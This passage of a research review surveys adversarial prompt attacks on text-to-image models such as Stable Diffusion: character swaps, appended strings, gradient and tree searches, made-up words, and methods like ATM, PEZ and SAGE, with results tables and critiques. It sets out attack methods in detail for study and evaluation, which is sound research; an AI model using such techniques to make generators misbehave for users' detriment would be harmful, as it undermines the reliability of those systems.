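If two letters share 40 pixels and together cover 50, the difference is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2.

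The attack first replaces the letters of "brown" with random characters, then restores the original letters, starting with the most visible changes, as long as the attack still works. For each character still altered, it tries five random alternatives and checks the resulting images. It uses the results to estimate the most promising direction of change, then picks the character from its pool that best fits that direction.

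This estimate replaces a gradient, which an attacker cannot compute without the model's weights. Characters have no meaning of their own, so CharGrad represents each character replacement by how much it changes a language model's vectors for the word and the whole prompt.

Kou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the image matches the attacked word less closely, relative to the rest of the prompt, than the clean image does. They divide the image's CLIP similarity to the rest of the prompt by its similarity to the attacked word, and require this ratio to be higher than the clean image's.

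The researchers tested CharGrad on Stable Diffusion with 1,000 captions each from COCO and Flickr30k. It changed 17.1% of the letters in the attacked word on COCO and 11.5% on Flickr30k. Random replacement changed about 80%, and the best of the adapted text attacks changed 24.7% and 21.8%. On COCO, CharGrad needed 92 queries for a basic attack and 220 after three rounds of refinement, compared with 112 and 579 for LeapAttack, a text attack that the researchers adapted to work on characters.

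Their main measure of success is harder to interpret. It divides the CLIP ratio by the total pixel difference, so an attack can score well just by making small changes. The reported pixel differences for CharGrad, around 70 to 80 per prompt, are also far too large for the formula above, which gives at most one per character, so they may be raw pixel counts. Without a plain success rate, it is hard to tell how often the dogs changed colour.

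### Strings at the end of the prompt

Zhuang and colleagues leave the original words alone and add a five-character string after them. Their search compares only text vectors. Its objective is:

minimise cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the same prompt with the string attached, and τ is CLIP's text encoder.

They tried three ways of minimising the similarity. A greedy search picks the five characters that lower it most. A genetic search randomly changes a population of 20 candidate strings and keeps the best, over 50 rounds. Projected gradient descent uses the encoder's gradients to choose among many possible tokens for the added position, in 100 steps.

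On their 20 test prompts, the greedy and gradient searches landed between random characters and the genetic search. The scores are raw cosines.

| String | Average CLIP score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.022 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.021 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.039 |
| Gradient search | 0.226 | 0.041 |
| Genetic search | 0.203 | 0.042 |

The genetic search lowered the score by 0.074, about twelve times as much as random characters did. The greedy search was much weaker, possibly because a character's effect depends on its neighbours. The tokenizer may join several characters into one token, so the five characters that work best individually may not form the best string. The standard deviation of the scores also increased after an attack.

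### Removing one object

In the version described so far, the string may change the picture in any way. Zhuang and colleagues also built a targeted version, which is meant to remove one object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. It depends on finding the entries of the text vector that respond to that object.

Suppose the object is "a young man". ChatGPT writes ten simple sentences that end with the phrase, such as "A bird flew high in the sky and a young man". The researchers then delete the phrase from each sentence and subtract the shorter sentence's text vector from the longer one's. The ten difference vectors show how adding the phrase changes each entry of the text vector.

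An entry counts as influential if the phrase consistently pushes it the same way. In symbols, entry j qualifies if

|sign(d₁ⱼ) + sign(d₂ⱼ) + … + sign(dₙⱼ)| > εn

where dᵢⱼ is entry j of the i-th difference vector, n is the number of sentences and ε is a threshold. With n = 10 and ε = 0.9, the sum must exceed 9. Ten values of +1 or −1 can add up to 10 or 8 but not to 9, so in practice all ten sentences have to agree.

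If the signs were random, an entry would pass this test with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so on average only one or two of the 768 entries would pass by chance.

The result is a mask I with a 1 for every influential entry and a 0 for all others. The search then minimises the similarity on those entries alone:

minimise cos(τ(x) ⊙ I, τ(x′) ⊙ I)

where ⊙ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. Nothing in this formula penalises changes to the other entries. It removes the reward for changing them, which is a weaker form of protection.

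To measure how well the strings removed an object, the researchers compared the images with the text "This is a photo of" followed by the object's name. The average score was 0.229 without a string and 0.223 with a random one. The greedy search lowered it to 0.204, the gradient search to 0.189 and the genetic search to 0.186. In their example images, a bicycle disappears but the brick wall behind it remains, and a plate disappears from under an apple.

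These scores cover only the object the attack tries to remove. Example images are the only evidence that the rest of the picture survives. There is also no comparison score for pictures known to lack the object, so it is unclear whether 0.186 means the object disappeared from most images or only some.

### Why a bicycle became a robot

One untargeted string, which began with "E$9", made Stable Diffusion draw robots when it was appended to the clean prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall". Zhuang and colleagues suspected a link to the film *WALL-E*, whose title character is a robot, because the prompt ended in "wall" and the string began with "E".

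They tested this by making the connection more explicit, with ten images per prompt from the same seeds.

| End of the prompt | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| "brick wall" | 0.293 |
| "brick wall" plus the five-character string | 0.217 |
| "brick wall E" | 0.297 |
| "brick wall WALLE" | 0.291 |
| "brick wall-E" | 0.285 |

Adding "E" or "WALLE" had almost no effect on the score, and changing "wall" to "wall-E" only occasionally produced something like a robot. The letter E alone therefore can't explain the attack. The researchers didn't try the other four characters without the E, so the E may still contribute in combination with them. A tester's interpretation of a string, however plausible, is only a guess until someone has tried the obvious alternatives.

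### Tree search, and a much larger test

*CAHS-Attack*, from November 2025, edits the prompt itself and appends a string to it. It too needs CLIP's text encoder but no gradients, and it minimises the same cosine similarity as the five-character attack.

A genetic search starts by replacing exactly three characters in the prompt. One such replacement turns "bicycle" into "bic)cle". At each later step, the search either tries a new character in a position it has already changed, or restores one changed character and changes a different one, so the number of edits stays at three.

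A tree search then builds a three-character string to go at the end. Each branch of the tree adds one character. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats the following steps:

1. Follow the branches that have given the lowest average similarity so far.
2. Add a new character at the end of the chosen branch.
3. Fill the remaining places with random characters several times, and score each complete string with the text encoder.
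4. Pass the scores back up the tree, so that the next round starts with better estimates.

Standard tree search uses only the averages. This version also records the best string it finds, because a very damaging string may lie on a branch with a mediocre average.

The test used 50,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each attack and prompt set, far more than the earlier tests. The short prompts are "A photo of" followed by one of 1,000 object names, and the long ones are detailed descriptions from ChatGPT. The table includes results for the earlier attacks and for parts of the new one. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, so a higher number means a greater difference.

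| Attack | CLIP score, short prompts | CLIP score, long prompts | FID, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.318 | 18.5 |
| Five-character string, greedy | 0.276 | 0.313 | 23.9 |
| Five-character string, genetic | 0.257 | 0.318 | 31.3 |
| Gradient search | 0.263 | 0.325 | 29.7 |
| ATM | 0.269 | 0.331 | 30.1 |
| Tree search for a string only | 0.259 | 0.323 | 26.7 |
| Three edits in the prompt only | 0.163 | 0.256 | 65.6 |
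| Three edits plus "###" | 0.160 | 0.257 | 110.8 |
| Full attack | 0.149 | 0.253 | 118.9 |

The five-character string did much worse here than in its original test. The genetic version lowered the score by 0.022 on short prompts and had no effect on long ones, compared with a drop of 0.074 on the 20 prompts that Zhuang and colleagues used. Researchers don't always tune a rival method as carefully as their own, which may explain part of the gap. But the larger test is probably the better guide to the attack's general performance, because 20 prompts is a small sample.

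The three edits inside the prompt account for most of the new attack's success, with about 89% of the fall in CLIP score on short prompts and 95% on long ones. *CAHS-Attack* credits the tree search with finding strings that suit each prompt, but a fixed "###" lowered the score to 0.160, nearly as far as the tree search's 0.149. Adding "###" to the edited prompts raised FID from 65.6 to 110.8, and the tree search added only another 8.

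The full attack also changes six characters, one more than the five-character string, and it may change the object's name. In a prompt like "A photo of a hen", three replacements can erase the only word that specifies the picture, so failing to draw a hen is then hardly an error. This may partly explain why the scores fell so far on short prompts.

### What each search costs and needs

The searches differ most in whether they have to generate images.

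| Search | What the attacker needs | Effort per prompt | Images during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling the key words (t-test version) | the generator's images and a CLIP model to score them | 15 to 21 queries on average | about 220 to 320 |
| CharGrad | the generator's images, a CLIP model and a language model | 84 to 243 queries on average | apparently one per query |
| Five-character string, greedy | text vectors from the encoder | not reported | none |
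| Five-character string, genetic | text vectors from the encoder | about 1,000 candidate strings | none |
| Five-character string, gradient | the encoder's weights | 100 steps | none |
| Tree search with three edits | text vectors from the encoder | not reported | none |

The misspelling attack uses far fewer queries than CharGrad, but the two generate roughly similar numbers of images in total, because Gao and colleagues typically generate 15 images per query while CharGrad appears to generate one. All the experiments in the misspelling study together took about 250 days of computing on A100 graphics processors.

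Searches that use only the text encoder avoid this computation. Zhuang and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one that needed 10,000 queries to the image generator for a single prompt. All the experiments in *CAHS-Attack* ran on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

The saving depends on knowing which encoder the target uses. For a closed system, an attacker would have to guess the encoder or use a search that needs only images. Gao and colleagues tried their search of this kind on DALL-E 2 and show several altered images, but give no success rate. If the target has more than one encoder, an encoder-based search has to shift the outputs of all of them, so the attack on SDXL averaged over its two encoders.

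A search that uses only the text encoder can also favor the wrong prompts, because the change that moves the text vectors furthest may not damage the image most. In the large 2025 test, ATM lowered the similarity between clean and altered short prompts to 0.522, while the five-character string found by genetic search lowered it only to 0.600. But the string damaged the images more, with a CLIP score of 0.257 compared with 0.269 for ATM. A tester can use the encoder to narrow down thousands of candidates, but has to generate images to find out which of them work.

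## Replacing, adding and inventing words

An attacker who changes whole words can avoid typos and strange symbols, but the search is harder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a vocabulary of 49,407 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ ways to fill five places in a prompt. Gradients are also a poor guide to the effect of swapping one word for another, because they describe the effect of small changes, and a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

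*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces ATM (Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models), which searches over probabilities instead of words. ATM gives every word in the vocabulary a score for each position in the prompt that the attack may change. These scores vary continuously, so gradients can adjust them. ATM can replace existing words or add new ones, and it needs access to the model's weights.

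### Turning scores into words

For each place in the prompt, ATM converts the scores into weights with a formula known as the Gumbel-Softmax:

wᵢ = exp((ωᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((ωⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here ωᵢ is the score of word i, and gᵢ is a new random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution each time. The temperature τ > 0 controls how evenly the formula spreads the weight across words. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the word whose score plus noise is highest. The noise makes the search try different words early on instead of settling on the one that currently scores highest.

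Suppose the prompt is "A photo of a salmon and a ___" and the vocabulary has only three words, each with a vector of two numbers. All the values are invented.

| Word | Vector | Score ω | Noise g | Total | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feather | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| river | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| lamp | (1, 1) | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

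ATM fills the blank with the weighted average of the three vectors. At τ = 1 the average is (0.45, 0.63), which doesn't correspond to any word. At τ = 0.1 it is (0.02, 0.98), so the text encoder receives almost exactly the vector for "river". The average still changes smoothly with the scores, so ATM can compute a gradient.

"River" won this draw only because of the noise. Over many draws, "feather" would win about 51% of the time, "river" 31% and "lamp" 19%. If the gradients show that "feather" damages the picture more, ATM raises its score. At a score of 2.0, "feather" would win 74% of the draws.

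### Protecting the noun and fooling the classifier

Deleting "salmon" from the prompt would be an easy way to get a picture without a salmon. To prevent this, Du and colleagues use a mask M, which is 0 at the position of the object's noun and 1 everywhere else:

c′ ← (1 − M) · c + M · c′

In this formula c is the clean prompt and c′ is the altered one. Wherever M is 0, the original word comes back.

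ATM then generates an image x, and a CLIP-based classifier scores it against 1,000 possible labels. The search tries to reduce the margin loss:

ℓ = max(0, h(x)ᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ h(x)ᵢ + κ)

The term h(x)ᵧ is the score of the correct label, the next term is the best score among all the other labels, and κ is a margin, which Du and colleagues set to 30. If "salmon" scores 28 and its closest rival scores 22, the loss is 28 − 22 + 30 = 36. If the rival then leads by 27 to 24, the loss is 27. It reaches zero only when the rival leads by at least 30. The CLIP scores plotted in the paper run from about 12 to 30, so on that scale no rival could lead by 30, and the search would continue until its last step. The paper's final formula maximises this loss, presumably by mistake, since the attack works better as the loss falls. Two extra terms encourage fluent text and a meaning close to the original.

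The attack has two stages:

1. **Search.** For 100 steps, ATM draws a prompt from the current scores, restores the protected noun, generates an image, classifies it and adjusts the scores.
2. **Sampling.** ATM draws 100 prompts from the finished scores, generates an image from each, and keeps the prompts whose images the classifier mislabels.

### Results for 1,000 objects

Du and colleagues tested ATM on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The short prompts were "A photo of" followed by the class name. GPT-4 wrote the long prompts, and people checked them. The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of classes. Text similarity is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the clean and altered prompts.

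| Prompts | Changes | Success rate | Text similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | none | – | 1.00 | 18.51 |
| | random | 79.2% | 0.69 | 29.21 |
| | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 | 30.09 |
| Long | none | – | 1.00 | 17.95 |
| | random | 41.4% | 0.94 | 24.16 |
| | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 | 29.65 |

Random changes succeeded on 79.2% of the short prompts, so using scores and gradients raised the success rate by only about 12 percentage points, to 91.1%. A prompt like "A photo of an ant" has so few words that almost any change affects a large part of it.

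The measurement may also inflate both figures. One of ATM's short prompts is "a photo of an ant and a buzzard". A picture that correctly shows both animals would still count as a success if the classifier labelled it "buzzard". Classifiers also make mistakes without any attack, and the CLIP versions that Du and colleagues tested mislabelled 16% to 23% of images from clean short prompts. A success rate on short prompts is therefore weak evidence that an attack works unless it is compared with a random baseline.

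On long prompts, which are a better test, ATM leads the random method by 40 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ATM also changed the prompts more. But a shorter search of 50 steps reached a 68.7% success rate with a text similarity of 0.97, so ATM finds more damaging words than chance does. It also worked with a different sampler, DPM-Solver, where its success rate of 76.5% was slightly lower than with the original sampler.

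### When the new word changes the request

The mask keeps the noun unchanged, but ATM's other edits can still change what the prompt asks for. ATM changed "A cornet musical instrument similar to a trumpet" to "A cornet keyboard is similar to a trumpet", and "conch snails" to "conch sharks". A model that generates a keyboard or a shark from these prompts has arguably followed them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues banned character edits that create a different English word for the same reason. Without the ban, their attack changed "bear" to "beer" and "bananas" to "bandanas", and Stable Diffusion correctly drew beer and bandanas.

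The same standard would exclude many of ATM's replacements, but not all of its additions. An image generated from "A photo of an ant and a buzzard" should still contain an ant, so leaving it out is a real mistake, though including the buzzard is not.

### Four ways to lose an object

Du and colleagues examined the successful prompts to try to learn why objects disappear. Their preprint describes four patterns. The published version moves one of them, word order, to an appendix, while Du's 2024 thesis, *Gradient-based Automatic Attack of Text-to-Image Model*, lists all four.

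**Generation speed.** One long prompt describes a mountain with "steep slopes and a peak". When ATM changed "peak" to "peafowl", the picture showed a peafowl and no mountain. The researchers then encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and gave the model both sets of vectors. The mountain still almost vanished, so the other words in the long prompt were not the cause.

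Their explanation is that some objects take shape earlier than others during denoising, and that the faster object claims the outline. They define speed as

v(t) ≈ s(t) − s(t + 1)

where t counts down to zero and s(t) is the structural similarity between the unfinished image and the final one, with 1 meaning identical. If the similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.46 in one step, the speed is 0.06. Speeds varied widely across 1,000 images of different classes. This makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers don't test across many pairs whether the faster object really wins. Their rule that the slower object will not be visible is surely too strong, since Stable Diffusion can draw two objects in one picture.

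**Similar outlines.** The prompt "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To find out why, Du and colleagues started an image with the salmon prompt, then switched to "a photo of a feather" after about eight of the 50 steps. The result closely resembled the image from the combined prompt. When they switched to "a photo of a magician" instead, no magician appeared, because the early fish outline didn't suit one. This pattern is the best supported of the four because the researchers changed the process directly and got the result they expected.

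The shared shape can also come from something that isn't in the prompt. Given "a photo of a howler monkey and a snake", the model draws a tree trunk with the monkey, and the trunk merges with the snake.

**Double meanings.** The prompt "a photo of a bat" usually produces the animal. Adding "and a ball" replaces the animal with a stick-like object. A map showing which words influence each part of the image linked this object to "bat". Du and colleagues treat this as an attack, but the model has probably interpreted the new prompt correctly, since most people would also picture sports equipment.

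**Word order.** One long prompt describing clogs begins with "A type of footwear" and ends by mentioning Dutch and Scandinavian cultures. Replacing "footwear" with an unrelated object made that object appear instead of the clogs, but replacing "Dutch" with the same word did not. The two words differ in more than position, though, because "footwear" names the kind of object. In a cleaner test, prompts listed a cat, clogs and a third object in all six possible orders, and the pictures varied with the order. CLIP's left-to-right processing may contribute to this.

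Three of these patterns depend on a second object competing with the first. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that ATM's prompts often contain several objects. Stable Diffusion often leaves one out of the image even without an attack, so ATM partly exploits a known weakness.

### Steering with queries alone

ATM succeeds with any wrong label. It is harder to make a model draw one particular object, especially for an attacker who has only the generated images to go on. Maus, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, search for four tokens that do this, either as a complete prompt or in front of an ordinary one. Their method repeats four steps:

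1. Propose four points in a space of token vectors. With 768 numbers per token, this means choosing 3,072 numbers.
2. Round each point to the nearest allowed token.
3. Generate five images from the resulting prompt and use an image classifier to estimate how likely each is to show the chosen object.
4. Use the average result to choose the next points.

Words are discrete, but the rounding step lets the search move through continuous space while the image generator receives only real tokens. The vectors represent the vocabulary as points in that space and don't have to come from the model under attack.

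Maus and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which points to test next. Square Attack changes a random tenth of the numbers and keeps the change if the result improves. TuRBO fits a statistical model to all the results so far and looks for promising points in a box around the best point found. The box grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures.

An attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 counted as successful if the classifier ranked the chosen object first in most of the five images. Each broad category in the table covers several ImageNet classes. For example, "wolf" covers timber wolves and white wolves.

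| Allowed prompt | TuRBO, single classes | Square Attack, single classes | TuRBO, broad categories | Square Attack, broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four tokens | 18.5% | 1.5% | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| No tokens that produce the object alone | 58.3% | 8.3% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Same restriction, followed by an ordinary prompt | 25.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 0.0% |

The success rate was higher with the most useful tokens banned because of the choice of objects. The first row covers 400 classes and 150 categories, while the other two cover only 12 classes and 20 categories, all taken from those for which the unrestricted search had already succeeded.

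The first row also shows how hard it is to search without gradients. TuRBO could use the object's name, which was a single token for each of the 400 classes, but it succeeded for fewer than one in five classes.

One successful prompt, "Pegasus yorkshire wwii taken a picture of the ocean", produced images of aircraft, although none of the four added tokens did so alone. Another put two fragments before "a picture of a mountain" and consistently produced images of dogs.

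The search allowed up to 5,000 prompts per object, or 10,000 for the task in the last row. With five images per prompt, a single attack could generate up to 25,000 or 50,000 images, compared with a few hundred for the misspelling attack by Gao and colleagues. Maus and colleagues report run times of 30 to 60 minutes on one A100, which seems short for that many images, so many runs probably stopped early.

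### Always testing real words

An attacker with access to the text encoder can steer more efficiently. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, first generate ten reference images of the chosen object, such as a pizza. They then look for words that move the prompt's CLIP vector towards the vectors of those images. The loss is

L = (1/U) Σᵤ [1 − cos(fᵤ, f(x̃))]

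where U is the number of reference images, fᵤ is the vector of image u, and f(x̃) is the vector of the altered prompt.

Like the method of Maus and colleagues, this one rounds to the nearest token, but it also uses gradients. At each step, it finds the real tokens nearest to its working vectors, computes the gradient at those tokens' vectors, and uses that gradient to update the working vectors. One update may be too small to change which token is nearest, but the updates add up until a different token is closer. ATM, by contrast, computes its gradients from blends of words, which only approximate real words.

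The attack keeps every noun in the prompt and replaces other words, or adds five words at the end. It uses only English tokens and excludes those linked to the ten words closest in meaning to the target. Zhang, Wang and Liu tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 100 prompts and ten target objects, including a toucan, a tractor and a mushroom, and generated ten images for each combination. They don't clearly define "accuracy" over ten images, but it rises with the number of images, so a combination appears to count as a success if at least one image shows the target.

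| Method | Replacing words: any of ten images | Replacing words: all images | Adding five words: any of ten images | Adding five words: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ATM | 2.2% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| RIATIG | 4.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Zhang, Wang and Liu | 44.8% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 17.9% |

RIATIG searches with a genetic algorithm and doesn't use gradients. Du and colleagues built ATM to cause any error, not to produce a chosen object, so its low figures don't show that it is a weak attack in general.

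Among the word replacements, changing only the verb succeeded most often, putting the target in at least one of the ten images in 14.7% of cases, compared with 8.3% for adjectives and adverbs and 7.3% for prepositions. Adding one word at the end of the prompt succeeded in 4.8% of cases, and adding three succeeded in 24.4%.

The examples weaken the case that the attack exposes a flaw. "A slot is placed carefully somewhere secure pepperoni" produced a pizza. The word "deere", as in the tractor maker John Deere, helped produce tractors, and "pelican" helped produce a toucan. The ban on close relatives of the target word does not cover these words, but they still suggest the target. The attack succeeded in 66.9% of cases where CLIP itself already matched the altered prompt to the target object, compared with 21.8% overall. So in many of the successes, the model was following a prompt whose meaning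 had changed.

The experiment also supports Du and colleagues' idea that outlines form early. For successful prompts with one added word, Zhang, Wang and Liu could recognise the final object in the first attention map 83.6% of the time.

Changing the style of a picture while keeping its subject proved harder. With replaced words, 10.6% of images had the chosen style, such as watercolour, compared with 3.7% for clean prompts. Removing the part of the loss that preserves the subject raised this to 30.1%, but the classifier recognised the original object in 68.4% of images, down from 85.7%.

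### Swaps that work in one direction

Some objects replace others easily but are hard to replace themselves. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, tried to turn the swan in the prompt "a swan swimming in a lake" into a horse by adding five tokens to the end. All ten attempts failed, but nine out of ten attempts to turn a horse into a swan succeeded. They also turned a plane at sunset into a hot air balloon in 80% of attempts, but never a balloon into a plane.

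Their search maximises

S = cos(H(target), H(x)) − cos(H(original), H(x))

where x is the altered prompt and H joins the vectors of all 77 tokens into one long vector. Gradients suggest five candidate tokens for each added position. The search then makes 512 new prompts by picking randomly among the candidates, keeps the best, and repeats this 100 times. An attack succeeds if most of its five images match the target description, according to a vision-language model that agreed with human judges on 86% of a sample.

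Shahgir and colleagues first suspected that the model is more likely to generate the more natural of two scenes, such as a swan swimming in a lake rather than a horse. But the difference in perplexity between the two descriptions was almost uncorrelated with success (r = 0.05). Two other measures predicted success better.

One is the base success rate, the share of 64 images that show the target when the prompt simply asks for it. The other compares both objects with the model's default. The researchers leave the object blank, as in "A ___ swimming in a lake", and check whether the target or the original is closer to that text vector. (The printed formula subtracts similarities, which would reverse the sign, but the paper's examples make sense only if the measure is a distance.)

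The table gives average success rates for 100 handwritten pairs and for 1,000 pairs that the researchers generated from COCO captions. A target counts as reliable if its base success rate is at least 90%.

| Target object | Handwritten pairs | COCO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, closer to the default | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| Reliable, further from the default | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Unreliable, closer to the default | 17.4% | 12.9% |
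| Unreliable, further from the default | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| All pairs | 26.4% | 18.9% |

The paper's main contrast, between 60% and 5%, comes from groups of only 27 and 19 handwritten pairs. The pattern is weaker in the COCO pairs, partly because some describe nearly the same scene. The two measures help predict success but leave much of the variation unexplained. Stable Diffusion's defaults can be surprising; for an aquarium, it tends towards a turtle rather than a fish.

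The added tokens often include the target's name or a close synonym. "A guitar in a music store. serendipity upright three bank piano" produced an image of a piano. When the researchers banned "castle", the search used "palace" and "chateau", or spelled the word in pieces. Such a prompt names both objects, so the success rate mostly measures which one the model draws. The same competition between objects made the peafowl displace the mountain.

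Work by Shahgir and colleagues also helps to explain why strings of symbols are weaker. When they limited the search to keyboard characters, much like the five-character attack, it could remove an object but not replace it with a chosen one. They suspect that such characters can disturb the text vectors but can't add new information to them. Colours were hard to change even with the unrestricted attack, which never turned a red car blue.

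### Made-up words

The attacks described so far use existing tokens, but an attacker can also invent words. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) combined pieces of words from several languages and gave the results to DALL-E 2. He called this macaronic prompting, after an old term for text that mixes languages.

| Object | German | Italian | French | Spanish | Made-up word |
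|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Vögel | uccelli | oiseaux | pájaros | uccoisegeljaros |
| Butterfly | Schmetterling | farfalla | papillon | mariposa | farpapmaripterling |
| Lizard | Eidechse | lucertola | lézard | lagarto | eidelucertlagarzard |
| Rabbit | Kaninchen | coniglio | lapin | conejo | coniglapkaninc |

Each of these words produced the intended animal, probably because of how the tokenizer splits them. If several of the fragments come from words for "bird", they may all push the picture in the same direction. But the pieces don't have to match the tokenizer's own divisions, since "Oisvogajaro", which cuts the words at different points, also produced birds.

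The same mechanism may explain why the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL-E 2 draw birds. Daras and Dimakis had reported this effect earlier and suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary. Millière points out that the phrase shares its first tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

Some made-up words contain no recognisable pieces and affect the image through their general appearance. "Woldenbüchel" produced what looked like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. The foreign letters that Struppek and colleagues tested similarly changed the culture in the picture. Invented Latin species names produced plants and animals, and adding English fragments made the results more specific. For example, "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects.

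The words don't always work on other models. DALL-E mini, which has a different design and tokenizer, drew mushrooms for "farpapmaripterling", although both it and DALL-E 2 drew butterflies for another blend, "maripofarterling". For "voiscellpajaraux", DALL-E 2 drew birds and DALL-E mini drew houses. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have drawn French-looking architecture because the word looks French.

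Millière presents sample images but no success rates, so his study shows that made-up words can work but not how often. *MacPrompt* (2026) found that mixed-language words still influence the images Stable Diffusion generates, so the effect isn't limited to the models of 2022.

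## Rewriting the whole prompt

A sentence-level attack can replace every word of a prompt, so the label covers procedures with little in common. Some researchers optimise all the tokens at once and produce unreadable strings. Others search among ordinary sentences for ones that the model gets wrong. Researchers can also skip the search, rephrase a prompt according to a rule of logic and check whether the picture stays the same. Studies of evading safety filters also use language models to rewrite prompts, and Zhang and colleagues note that these rewrites are fluent.

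### Unreadable strings that carry a picture

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, an algorithm for recovering a prompt from an image. PEZ searches for tokens that make Stable Diffusion generate similar images. It works much like the later attack by Zhang, Wang and Liu. It moves the prompt's CLIP vector towards the image's, computing each gradient at the nearest real tokens but applying it to a continuous copy of the prompt.

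Suppose two tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step moves 0.2 to the right. A method that starts at 0 and rounds to the nearest token after every step moves to 0.2 and returns to 0 each time. PEZ keeps an unrounded copy, which moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1.

Wen and colleagues also tested a method that rounds after every step, and PEZ had only a small advantage over it in practice. Across four collections of images, the pictures from PEZ's prompts scored 0.005 to 0.009 higher in CLIP similarity to the originals.

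In one experiment, researchers extracted a style from a few sample pictures as a text string that begins "resonvillains stargazing illustration tutorials sma internationalwomensday watercolor". They placed the string after "a tiger in the style of" to get a tiger in that style. Words such as "illustration" and "watercolor" describe the samples, but much of the rest means nothing to a reader.

The strings are also short. PEZ scored 0.674 on COCO photographs with eight tokens. CLIP Interrogator, which combines a caption with stock keywords and uses up to 77 tokens, scored slightly higher at 0.690. Longer strings always matched the picture better under the CLIP model used in the search, but the generated images stopped improving beyond about 16 tokens.

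Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, explain why this kind of search produces gibberish. The aim is to find the text T that makes the image I most probable. By Bayes' theorem,

P(I | T) = P(I) · P(T | I) / P(T)

P(I) is the same for every prompt, so the search in effect maximises P(T | I) / P(T). Dividing by P(T) rewards text that is rare in general. With invented numbers, a sensible caption might have P(T | I) = 0.01 and P(T) = 0.001, a ratio of 10. Jumbled text with P(T | I) = 0.001 and P(T) = 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, so it scores higher even though it is ten times less likely as a description of the image.

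Kim and colleagues instead use a language model to propose the words and favour probable text. With 16 tokens, their prompts scored 0.650 on COCO, compared with 0.687 for PEZ. Starting from an image-captioning model and allowing 32 tokens raised the score to 0.718, so a readable prompt can reproduce a picture well.

This is still roughly the state of the field. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows a gradient-based method producing "A tiger !!, gtrth big", and reports that readable alternatives tend to miss fine detail. *EDITOR* (2025) is a partial exception, because it uses gradients but starts from a caption and converts the result back into a sentence. In one of its examples, "A slice of pie on top of a white plate near a fork" comes back as "there's a piece of cake on a plate with a fork", which is clear but changes the pie to cake.

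An image generated from a PEZ string is hard to call a failure, because no reader could say what the correct image would be. The strings show that CLIP embeds some nonsense text close to real images. A string becomes an attack only when someone adds it to a prompt for a different image.

### Ordinary sentences that fail

SAGE looks for sentences that a person would understand and the model gets wrong. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, a paper previously titled *Intriguing Properties of Text-guided Diffusion Models*, start from a template such as "A photo of a cat" and extend it one word at a time:

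1. LLaMA, a language model, proposes at least 100 words that could come next.
2. SAGE creates artificial vectors for the next two words. Over up to 100 steps, it uses gradients to adjust them so that the cat disappears from the picture, while keeping the first vector close to one of the proposed words.
3. SAGE adds the proposed word closest to the finished first vector, then starts again with the longer prompt.

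The search stops when the sentence is complete or has gained ten words. The second vector lets SAGE look ahead, because a word that does no harm by itself may make the next one more damaging. Truong and colleagues correctly label the attack white-box, since the gradients pass through the image generator and the attacker therefore needs the model's weights.

SAGE uses image classifiers to check whether the cat has disappeared, but a search for low classifier scores can easily fool the classifier instead of the generator. Liu and colleagues found that this explained most of the failures they first recorded. They combined several classifiers and an object detector, then added a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects, which is harder to mislead with odd textures or styles. In 40 repeated searches, adding this classifier raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

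Three human raters also scored each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. The researchers generated 100 images for each prompt and called a search successful if more than 10% of them failed. The table gives results for 20 common objects. The greedy search uses the same language model, but tries every proposed word and keeps the one that lowers a single classifier's score the most.

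| Model | Search | Successful searches | Failed images per successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | greedy | 6.4% | 29.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 59.8% | 67.5% |
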